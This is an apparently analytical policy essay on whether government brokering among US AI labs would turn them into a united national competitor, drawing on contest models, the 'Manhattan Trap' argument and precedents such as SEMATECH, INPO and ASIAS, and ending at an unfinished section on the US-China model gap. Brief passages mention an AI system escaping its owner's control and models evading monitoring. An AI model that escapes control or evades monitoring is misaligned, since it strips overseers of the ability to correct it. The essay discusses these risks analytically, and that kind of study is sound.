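*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that some mergers reduce the joint profits of the firms that merge. The merged firm cuts its output to raise prices, and its competitors respond by producing more.

The contest has a similar problem. At the start, each of the five racers expects a net gain of 0.04V, which is a one-fifth chance of V minus the 0.16V it spends. Suppose three domestic labs unite and the fourth stays out. That leaves three competitors, each expecting 0.11V. The partners together expected 0.12V before, so they lose slightly, while the outside lab's expected gain almost triples. If all four unite, they expect 0.25V together, or 0.0625V each. That is more than 0.04V, but each lab would rather stay outside a union of the other three and expect 0.11V. Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000), in *Merger in Contests*,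 likewise find that merging can be profitable, depending on the number of contestants and how strongly effort determines the winner.

A voluntary union of labs would therefore tend to lose members, and a broker that wanted all of them in would need to offer money or apply pressure. The foreign rival would do best, without having to agree to anything. Its expected net gain rises from 0.04V to 0.25V when the four labs unite for a prize worth V.

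Labs that unite against a foreign rival may also expect to fight over the winnings later. This is a nested contest, in which groups compete first and the members of the winning group then compete with each other. If the four labs won V together and then held a four-way Tullock contest for it, they would spend 0.75V on that second contest. Beating the foreign rival is therefore worth only 0.25V to them, so k is 1/4. They would spend 0.04V on the foreign contest and the rival would spend 0.16V. Including the one-in-five chance of a fight at home afterwards, expected spending is 0.35V, less than half of the original 0.8V. Wärneryd, in *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization*, similarly found that people spend less in total fighting over national income under a layered federal system than under a single central government.

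AI labs, however, compete at home and abroad at the same time. The same AI model that takes customers from a domestic competitor also keeps the country ahead of a foreign one, so expecting a fight at home doesn't reduce labs' effort abroad the way it does in the nested model.

Free riding could more plausibly slow a coordinated group of labs. Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, finds that alliances tend to make conflict less severe because each member leaves the work to the others. If each of the four labs chose its own contribution and expected a quarter of the prize, they would again spend only 0.04V in total. A government can prevent this free riding by paying the labs' bills or assigning each a share of the work, which would turn a loose alliance into a serious national competitor.

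Dividing a united project into teams might restrain it a little. Inderst, Müller and Warneryd show in *Distributional Conflict in Organizations* that an organization with several divisions can waste less on internal power struggles than one without them, partly because few people compete within each division, and for only part of the prize. But the wider literature doesn't support a general rule. *When an effort-maximizing team architecture is unstable* (2026) cites earlier models in which forming groups can either raise or lower total effort.

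### Why a government might push its labs harder

In the early 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer explained why a government might subsidize its companies' research even if it cares only about national income. The subsidy commits the home company to more research than it would otherwise do. A foreign rival sees this and cuts back, and the home company earns profits that would have gone abroad. If both governments subsidize research, both countries can end up worse off.

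In a Tullock contest, subsidizing home effort helps only the side that is already stronger. Suppose two equal sides each spend 0.25V, where V is the value of winning. If the home government pays half of its side's costs, home effort rises to 0.44V, but foreign effort falls only to 0.22V. The home country's net gain, after the cost of the subsidy, drops from 0.25V to 0.22V.

Suppose instead that the home side values victory at 1.5V. Without a subsidy, it spends 0.36V and its rival spends 0.24V. If a government subsidy raises its spending to 0.56V, the rival cuts its own to 0.19V, and the home country's net gain rises from 0.54V to 0.56V. This improvement is small and depends on the rival spending less. But American leaders have said that their country is ahead, and officials who believe that have a reason to make the labs go faster than the labs would choose.

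A foreign company that fears for its profits may well cut back, but a foreign government that fears for its security is more likely to respond with its own program, because it can't switch to another business.

### The case that a united side would race harder

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in the essay collection *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that no start-up could handle it. He expected the security agencies to step in and some form of government project to exist by 2027 or 2028. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) also reports his warning that, without better barriers, American researchers would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within one or two years.

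Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Such a program would nearly fit the definition of a national competitor.

So far the government has not taken it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on track, while most of the political proposals had made no progress. The labs had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not spent trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start the project. Some of the deadlines have not yet passed.

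A country could also create a national project gradually, and confidential reports might help it do so. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from determined states without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Whether or not that is true, the agencies that defend the labs' secrets need to know what they are, so they have a good reason to ask for the reports.

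Security agencies would read those reports with a foreign rival in mind, and might pay a slow lab to go faster. The value the government puts on winning would then start to replace the lab's own, which would raise k in the contest.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think such a race would be disastrous for the country that started it. They accept two assumptions that lead people to support racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They then follow those assumptions to three dangers:

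- **War.** If the project could end China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, China might attack data centers or chip factories before the project finished.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the armed forces of a major power would threaten its owner too if it escaped. It would also have to improve very quickly to give a decisive advantage, which leaves little time to learn how to control it.
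- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a large lead is hard to keep safely, in reply to advocates of speed, who often say that such a lead would leave time for safety. The rival stays close if its spies can steal the project's work, and if they can't, it may attack because it has no other way to keep up.

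Their argument depends heavily on the first assumption. If AI spreads gradually through armies and economies, the first country to reach each stage gets only an advantage that others can match later, and a national project is less likely to start a war. But the project is also less worth building, so a government that expects gradual progress has little reason to create a national competitor.

### The case for restraint

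A united side has fewer domestic competitors to fear. In Gan's simulation, labs put 11 percent of their computing power into making models more capable when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project as a starting assumption, so the differences between these probabilities are more informative than their exact values. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race between two bitter rivals is also safer than a race among five.

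However, the simulated labs compete for a commercial prize, and two states might compete more fiercely. Gan measures the pressure to race by how much a one-month delay must reduce cumulative danger before a lab will accept it. The required cut is 5.0 percentage points with two labs and 8.3 with three. If a head start mattered twice as much to two states as it does to the labs, Gan's formula would give 9.5 points, more than for three labs. Having fewer racers therefore reduces the pressure only if a head start doesn't become much more important to those that remain.

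A government may also count more of the damage from a disaster than a company does. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their future profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the damage to society.

Katzke and Futerman think that governments which understand the danger would face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, and that isn't the game they describe.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state can expect 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is at least one in nine. An agreement to hold back could therefore work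 even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

Another of their examples shows how easily this can fail. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Even though it takes the full harm of losing control into account, it builds the system because stopping carries the greater risk of an outcome it considers at least as bad. A broker that reduced the 10 percent by improving safety would, on this reasoning alone, make the government more willing to go ahead. Only lowering the 20 percent, by making Chinese restraint more believable, gives it a reason to stop.

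A united side is also easier to bargain with. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, observes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that countries' self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. But a government can keep such an agreement only if its labs obey, so the control that makes a country a more dangerous competitor also makes its promises more credible. If Washington can't stop one of its five frontier labs, Beijing has little reason to rely on its promise.

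Forethought adds that a single American project might be slower than several, because it would be more bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. But bureaucracy is a poor way to make AI development safer, because it can delay safety research too. China might also slow the project deliberately, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought thinks one project's model weights would probably be harder to steal than those of several labs, but China would put more effort into stealing them.

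Both sides have a reasonable case because they have different governments in mind. A government that unites its labs because it fears an accident will keep k low. If its motive is fear of China, it will raise k and find it harder to pause. Forethought prefers several projects under rules that stop them from cutting corners. It considers those rules fairly feasible, and they would reduce the race among firms without creating a single national team.

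### Which kinds of brokering unite the labs?

A broker can slow labs down without giving them a shared prize. This table lists arrangements by how much they unite the labs, from least to most. The last column shows how a suspicious foreign government would probably interpret each one.

| Arrangement | What the labs share | What still divides them | Suspicious foreign reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared testing** | Test methods and some results | Models, plans, customers and profits | A product-safety rule |
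| **Warnings of theft and attacks** | Facts about threats | The same | A defense against foreign labs |
| **Pacing agreement** | A limit on speed | Research and profits | A slowdown, or cover for secret work |
| **State contracts** | A powerful customer | Commercial sales | Military mobilization |
| **Pooled research and computing** | Discoveries and chips | Products, if they still sell separately | An attempt to pull far ahead |
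| **Single project** | Everything | Rivalry between teams | A new Manhattan Project |

A shared test hardly changes what a lab wants. A lab that passes still gains by taking customers from a lab that fails, and the test doesn't make beating China any more valuable. A foreign government could use the same test on its own labs, which might make a later agreement between the countries easier.

Sharing warnings gives the labs a common enemy, which brings them slightly closer to a common purpose. The CATS Act would protect both warnings and joint delays, but its sponsors present it almost entirely as a defense against China. In his office's announcement, Senator Jim Banks calls AI a race "that America can't afford to lose," and Senator Schiff says the bill would counter foreign theft. One supporter quoted there praises the bill for preserving America's technological edge, and another for advancing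 the country's leadership in AI. A Chinese official who read this would reasonably conclude that any delay under the bill was part of a plan to stay ahead. The sponsors probably need that language to get the bill through Congress, so an American broker may have to accept a less persuasive message abroad to get its legal authority.

A pacing agreement sets a common speed for the labs but lets each keep its own prize. This is the arrangement in which the labs split 0.25V of effort four ways and every project is smaller than before. From abroad, however, a lab that has slowed down looks much like one that has stopped announcing its results. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments exchange information on the locations of major data centers and the capabilities of unreleased models. A broker that reads confidential reports would already have much of this information. But labs that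 gave it to their own government in confidence might object to sending any of it to Beijing, and would report less if they expected that.

A government contract that pays several labs to build one system together unites them, while a large contract for whichever lab is best gives them a bigger domestic prize to compete for. Suppose the second kind raises the value of winning from V to 1.5V for each of the four separate labs. Together they would then spend 1.125V, up from 0.64V. In the model, the foreign rival, which still values winning at V, would drop out. A real rival government would be more likely to raise its own stakes, resulting in a fierce race both among the domestic labs and with the foreign rival. Winner-take-all defense contracts are therefore of little use to a broker, even though they leave the labs divided.

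Military contracts also make a later international agreement harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman draw on research that finds arms control most likely to work when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not widely embedded in the rest of the country. They believe a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That seems doubtful for labs that train one model and sell it to both businesses and armies, since a government is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into a data center that its military depends on.

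Pooling research can almost completely end the race between firms. In Gan's simulation of competing labs, if every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, none can get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But foreign labs can read the published discoveries too. If the labs share discoveries only with each other, they remove the waste that was slowing progress at the frontier and keep the benefit inside one country. A foreign government may find this more alarming than the original race, because its own labs would then be competing against four labs that share their secrets.

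A single project unites the labs most, but its design can limit how much. Forethought describes a central body that would do only the first stage of training and safety testing, then give several companies access to models close to the best available. The companies would adapt and sell these models, so they would still compete over products. But a rival government would mainly notice that one national body now trained the most powerful models.

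Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for such a project to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what the project could do, but then there would be little reason to race against that rival. The rival might not know how far the project has progressed, but that is unlikely when the work needs enormous data centers and thousands of people. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires the two countries to be so close that neither can spare time for safety.

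A broker that wants to slow the labs without uniting them can keep their research and computers separate and refuse to pass their reports to the offices that buy weapons. It can also publish the conditions under which the limits end. A foreign government might believe that an agreement was about safety if it ended as soon as the labs had better safeguards, but if it ended as soon as China caught up, China would know that the agreement was about competing with it.

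## What did earlier government-brokered alliances do?

In 1987 the United States helped create an alliance that came close to being a national competitor. Japanese companies had taken much of the world market for computer chips, and a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American chip makers might endanger national security. American companies including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. It soon had fourteen members, and the Defense Department paid about half of its $200 million annual budget.

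Governments have also brought rivals together to prevent accidents or clean up the air, which is closer to what a broker would want from AI labs. Those alliances used different methods and had mixed results.

### Chip makers that spent less without slowing down

SEMATECH tested manufacturing equipment and worked on etching finer circuits at a laboratory in Austin, Texas, to which its member companies sent about 220 of their own staff. It did not design or sell chips. The Defense Department could follow the joint research because it funded that work, but each company kept its other research secret and could spend as much as it liked on it. Congress had relaxed the antitrust rules for joint research three years before SEMATECH was founded.

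Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two ways a research alliance might change its members' research spending. Companies tend to neglect research that mostly benefits their rivals, so a joint commitment to do it could raise their spending. Companies also repeat each other's work, so sharing results could lower it.

To find out which effect was larger, Irwin and Klenow compared 71 American companies between 1970 and 1993, including six SEMATECH members. The members' research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, while other companies' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. After allowing for lasting differences between companies, their ages, their spending the year before and the industry's ups and downs, they estimated that membership had lowered research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales. On the members' 1991 sales of $20.7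 billion, that is about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of what the whole industry would otherwise have spent. The Defense Department's $100 million offset about a third of that reduction.

In their simplified model, each company needed to gain only a little from the joint research to produce this result. Suppose fourteen equal companies each contribute 1 percent of their sales and the government matches the money. Each company then gets the results of research that cost 28 percent of its own sales. If its total research spending, including the contribution, falls by 1.4 percent of sales, it must have cut its own research by 2.4 percent of sales. Each dollar of joint research therefore replaced less than nine cents of research at any one company, but about $1.20 across all fourteen.

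SEMATECH's members spent less on research, but in Irwin and Klenow's interpretation they learned as much as before. In 1992 the alliance even adopted a plan to shorten the time between new generations of chip technology. An official who judged the race by the companies' research budgets would have thought it was easing when the alliance was trying to speed it up. Officials could make the same mistake with AI labs that pooled their research.

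In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found serious faults in the earlier study. Twelve of its 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips, and one published estimate, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been 0.01. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the estimates still varied greatly with the method and the choice of companies. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than the $300 million figure.

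They also explained how sharing could have raised spending. Suppose two companies must each do $60 million of preliminary research before spending $30 million on a product that will earn $80 million. Alone, each would spend $90 million to earn $80 million, so neither starts. If they share the preliminary work, each spends $30 million on it and $30 million on its product, so both go ahead. Total research spending rises from nothing to $120 million. This could easily apply to AI, where cost keeps many companies from attempting a frontier model.

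The American chip industry recovered, and many people in it gave SEMATECH some of the credit. Irwin and Klenow were more cautious, because the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market had shifted from memory chips toward microprocessors.

SEMATECH favored large companies. Its membership fee was 1 percent of chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with chip sales of $20 million would have paid 5 percent, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3 percent. Some small companies said they could not afford to join. Until late 1991, manufacturers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help also had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. These rules could hold back newcomers whether or not anyone intended them to.

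### Why Japanese companies spent more

SEMATECH's founders were partly copying Japan. Between 1975 and 1985, Japanese companies and their government spent 130 billion yen, then about $591 million, on a joint project to develop very-large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits. The government paid 22 percent. The project produced advanced manufacturing technology, and Japanese chip makers went on to lead the world.

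VLSI was one of hundreds of such projects. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies that often took part in them spent more on research and got more out of it. A company's total research spending rose by about 2 percent for each additional consortium it joined. So the average Japanese consortium seems to have had the opposite effect to SEMATECH.

Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, attributes the difference to whether the members came from the same industry. Companies in the same industry know much the same things, so they mainly save money by not repeating each other's work. Companies from different industries have more to teach each other, but an electronics company can't make much use of an optics company's discoveries unless its own engineers study optics. It therefore does more research to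 learn from its partners.

Sakakibara compared 155 companies that had joined a consortium for the first time with 112 similar companies that had not. Joining lowered a company's research spending by 34 percent if all the members came from one industry, and raised it by 38 percent in the most diverse consortia. The average consortium was quite diverse, and its members' spending rose by about 13 percent.

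The extra private spending in Japan came from what the members could learn from each other. The subsidy doesn't explain the difference, because SEMATECH received a larger share of its budget from the government than VLSI did. In Sakakibara's results, doubling the subsidy per company reduced what companies spent themselves by 3.6 percent. A subsidy can still increase total research spending, since the government's money pays for research too, and it can persuade companies to join.

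By this logic, VLSI was probably more like SEMATECH than like the average Japanese consortium, because its members were chip makers working on the same problem. Governments that copied VLSI hoping to make companies spend more may have chosen the wrong model.

Frontier labs also resemble SEMATECH's members. They use similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers, so an alliance of labs alone would probably cut duplicated work. A national AI project would be more likely to include chip designers, power companies and weapons makers as well. Those companies could learn a lot from the labs, and the Japanese results suggest that each would do more research of its own in order to learn it. Officials who want to limit total effort should therefore worry more about a broad alliance than a narrow one.

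In a later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara counted patents in the technologies each consortium worked on. Their most cautious method showed a gain in patents of around 5 percent. Consortia did best when the research was basic and when members worked on similar technology but did not sell competing products. Frontier labs work on similar technology, but their products compete.

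The same paper suggests that members hid some of their progress. The Japanese government often required them to assign patents from the joint research to the consortium. The members' advantage in patenting leveled off or shrank around the time most consortia were ending, and then rose sharply. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies waited to patent useful discoveries until they could keep the patents. The companies may instead have needed time to build on what they had learned. But if they did delay, a government that had chosen the members, paid part of the cost and set the rules still couldn't see everything they had found.

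Each country's alliance also encouraged others. VLSI helped inspire SEMATECH, and SEMATECH influenced a new group of Japanese chip consortia in the mid-1990s. Europe and South Korea started their own programs. This fits the hypothesis that a national competitor provokes foreign ones, although governments may have been copying an apparent success as much as responding to a threat.

### An aircraft deal in four months

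When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its aircraft makers were fighting over patents. Wright-Martin held the Wright brothers' basic patent on the airplane and Curtiss held patents on important improvements, so each company could obstruct the other.

On March 23 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal body, proposed that the companies pool their patents. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* reports that Wright-Martin wanted a 5 percent royalty and the committee offered 1.25 percent. The government promised large orders if the companies agreed and threatened to take the patents if they refused. Wright-Martin and Curtiss accepted in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* reports that the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the pool, was formed on July 24 and soon held nearly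 200 patents.

The government needed no confidential reports to broker the deal, because patents are public. It knew whose patents were blocking whom and could offer terms that left both companies better off. Its power to buy aircraft and seize patents mattered far more than any private information. A government brokering a deal among AI labs would have similar power as a customer, and could make contracts depend on careful testing instead of larger output.

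The pool ended the patent fight, but American pilots still flew mostly French-built aircraft in combat. Critics called the association an "air trust" almost at once. It began as an emergency arrangement but lasted 58 years, until the Justice Department negotiated its end in 1975. That is a good argument for putting an end date in any agreement among AI labs.

### Car makers and cleaner exhaust

Sharing inventions can also reduce the effort companies put into developing them. In 1955 American car makers agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another. The federal government encouraged them to work together because exhaust fumes caused about 60 percent of the country's air pollution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had cooperated to delay pollution-control equipment.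 Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* noted the irony of the government suing over cooperation it had encouraged.

An agreement to share inventions can cause delay even if nobody orders an engineer to stop. Suppose a cleaner engine costs $10 million to develop, and being the only company to have one is worth $15 million because regulators will then make everyone else catch up, so each company has a reason to try. If the agreement lets rivals use the invention as soon as it works, the $15 million advantage disappears and nobody has a reason to spend the $10 million.

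The chip makers had a reason to keep doing research because their customers would pay for better chips. Few drivers would pay more for a car that improved other people's air. Much AI safety work is like cleaner exhaust, since many of the people it protects are not the lab's customers. If labs agree only to share all their safety research, each may wait for another to do it. The agreement should also set a minimum amount of safety research for each lab.

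Officials had trouble judging the car makers' claims about what was possible, because the companies knew the technology best and could all give the same answer. In California, independent manufacturers provided a check on those claims. State law required exhaust devices on new cars once the state had approved at least two. The car makers said they would not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the car makers found they could equip their 1966 models.

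The government's case never reached trial. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), the court considered a settlement that had taken eight months to negotiate. The companies paid no fines and admitted nothing. The settlement forbade them to share confidential information about emissions technology or to conspire to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced the settlement with its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), also without testimony or any finding of fact.

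Private plaintiffs who sued over the same conduct conceded in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, decided in 1973, that a specific delay was not at issue, and they didn't try to prove how long any device had been delayed. So nobody has established how much cleaner the air would have been. The 1964 episode is still enough to make a broker wary of asking a group of companies for one joint estimate of what they can do. The broker should collect the labs' estimates separately and compare them with estimates from someone who doesn't work for a lab.

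### Nuclear plants that share their ratings

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that meeting the government's requirements was not enough, according to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect plants and tells their owners what to improve.

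INPO keeps its evaluations private but makes sure chief executives hear them. The executives meet several times a year and must attend when they discuss plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal (2010). Those whose plants have done badly must answer for it in front of the others. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. INPO executive Jeff Place says it also collects performance data that companies can use to compare their reactors with the rest of the industry's (*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, American Nuclear Society, 2026).

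This is close to what a broker might do with AI labs, but nuclear executives learn about each other's safety, whereas labs would be most interested in each other's speed. Learning that another plant has a bad safety rating doesn't give an executive a reason to hurry. For most of INPO's early history, utilities also had little reason to exploit a rival's weakness, because each sold electricity mainly in its own territory. INPO survived after some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, which is mildly encouraging, but nuclear plants don't race to launch better products as AI labs do.

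The utilities accepted this scrutiny because any of them could suffer for another's mistake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says that recognizing this motivated them to support INPO, and Rees titled his account of the industry *Hostages of Each Other* after the same idea. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will pay, every reactor owner in the country must also contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

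AI labs have no such arrangement, but Congress could create one. Suppose a law made each lab pay $20 billion after a catastrophe at any of them. If one careless lab had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, each of its rivals would face an expected loss of $200 million a year. The rivals would have good reason to send inspectors, and to tell the government if the lab turned them away.

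INPO can't fine or close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can do both and has its own inspectors at every site. In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little result. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner a damning report, and the company's top executives soon left. Pressure from other executives seems to have worked much better once the government had acted.

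American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable after 1979, though new regulations and better equipment helped too. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes 1998 MIT modeling that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Place says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Safety work at a nuclear plant can therefore pay for itself, which helps explain why the utilities cooperated, whereas an AI lab usually loses money by delaying a model for safety.

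### Airlines that pool their data

Airlines share confidential safety data even though they compete for customers. In October 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It combines government records with the airlines' data, including reports that employees file voluntarily. Analysts can use it to find hazards that would look like isolated incidents to any one airline.

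Airlines take part in ASIAS because it guarantees that it will use their information only to advance safety, and because MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, holds their data and removes details that would identify the airlines.

These protections limit what the government can do. In December 2013 the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* found that FAA inspectors still had limited access to the system. An official could learn that many pilots were having trouble with the same approach to an airport, but an inspector might not learn that the airline he was inspecting had the worst record. A similar system for AI could be used to warn every lab about a new way that models evade monitoring, but a broker would not learn from it which lab was ahead or whether one was breaking an agreement. With so few labs, removing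 names would also hide very little.

The benefits of ASIAS are also hard to measure. MITRE's *Global Safety Data Aggregation Processing* (2021) quotes a former head of the FAA who said ASIAS had directly contributed to the country's aviation safety record. It also reports that the risk of dying on a domestic commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, but ASIAS didn't exist for most of that decade. MITRE attributes the drop to better aircraft, air traffic control, regulation and an earlier safety partnership between government and industry. By 2007, flying in the United States was already so safe that further improvement would be hard to detect.

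### What separated cooperation from collusion

The car makers, nuclear utilities and airlines all shared information that they kept from the public, and all had some official encouragement. Their arrangements differed in these respects:

| | Outside check | Penalty for bad conduct | Cost of one firm's failure to the others | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car makers** | Independent device makers, whom the agreement did not include | None in the agreement | Small | Less, according to the government |
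| **INPO** | Visiting reviewers and federal inspectors | Pressure from other executives, backed by federal fines and shutdowns | Large, partly by law | More |
| **ASIAS** | MITRE's analysts and the FAA | The FAA's usual penalties, kept separate from the pooled data | Moderate, because a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline | More |

Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The effect on safety work is probably the best one for an official to examine first, because it is the easiest to check. An official can see whether companies have kept a promise to admit inspectors or hand over data. A promise not to get ahead of each other is harder to verify, because an inspector may find only an empty laboratory and be given a plausible explanation for it.

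A pacing agreement resembles both kinds of promise. Labs agree to train or release less, as the car makers allegedly agreed to do less, but they can also promise to spend the time on safety. An agreement only to release no new models until June would be hard to distinguish from a cartel. An agreement would look much more like INPO if it required each lab to build and test a better monitoring system by June and let outsiders judge the result.

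Labs that want to cooperate would still lack two things the nuclear utilities had. No regulator can shut down an American AI lab the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. A lab also doesn't have to pay for another lab's accident, although a bad enough accident might lead Congress to restrict them all.

### The missing precedent

None of these alliances limited the pace of a technology that governments thought would be decisive in war. The American government considered aircraft and chips important to national defense, but in both cases it brought companies together to make them stronger. The agreements that improved safety covered power plants and passenger flights, where no foreign enemy would have gained from Americans taking more care.

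INPO and ASIAS also dealt with machines that people already understood fairly well. A reviewer at a nuclear plant can compare the plant with dozens of others and with decades of operating records. An evaluator judging the first model able to run its own research would have no such history. Running a reactor better also increases the electricity it produces, whereas a lab that pauses makes nothing new to sell until it starts again.

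SEMATECH is the best precedent for a national competitor that later opened up to foreign companies. It turned Japanese applicants away in its early years. In 1995, after the American industry had recovered, it decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for larger silicon wafers, and its federal funding ended the next year. By the early 2000s, five of the thirteen members of its successor, International SEMATECH, were foreign. The members had a commercial reason to share the cost of new equipment, and they no longer feared losing the industry to Japan. A government that believes it is in a close AI race would find the second condition much harder to meet.

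## How long can one country's labs slow down while foreign rivals continue?

How long a government will let its labs slow down depends partly on how close it thinks foreign rivals are. In late 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from about two to eight months, largely because they used different measures.

### What the estimates measure

Most of the estimates are about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies make the best ones, so readers can easily mistake the gap between open and closed models for the gap between China and the United States.

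Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it then grew by a day every day, regardless of how fast Moonshot was working on its next model.

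The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index, averaged over 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking skills alone. It matches the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests on two Chinese open models. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has only a few such simulations. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months.

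CAISI compared China's DeepSeek V4 with leading American models on nine tests, in fields from mathematics to software engineering. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum gave a looser estimate to a House subcommittee in June. He said that foreign models used to match American ones after 12 to 18 months, but that the delay had fallen to a few months, "something like that" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He named no models or tests, so his figure is an informed opinion from someone who works for the American labs.

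| Source | Comparison | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raschka** | Best open model and closed models, December 3 | General | 93 days |
| **Epoch AI** | Best open models and closed models, average since January | General | 4 months |
| **Barry** | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| **AISI** | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| **CAISI** | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | Five fields | About 8 months |
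| **Meserole** | Foreign and American models, June | General | 4 to 6 months |

The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 8 to 10 months when the questions are private, but 4 to 6 months when they are public. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

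The size of the American lead also depends on which skill is measured. In July, after Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 finished ahead of an Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, in a popular ranking of text models, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). An official worried about cyberattacks and one worried about lost sales could therefore reasonably disagree about how much time the United States had.

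### From a gap between models to a gap between countries

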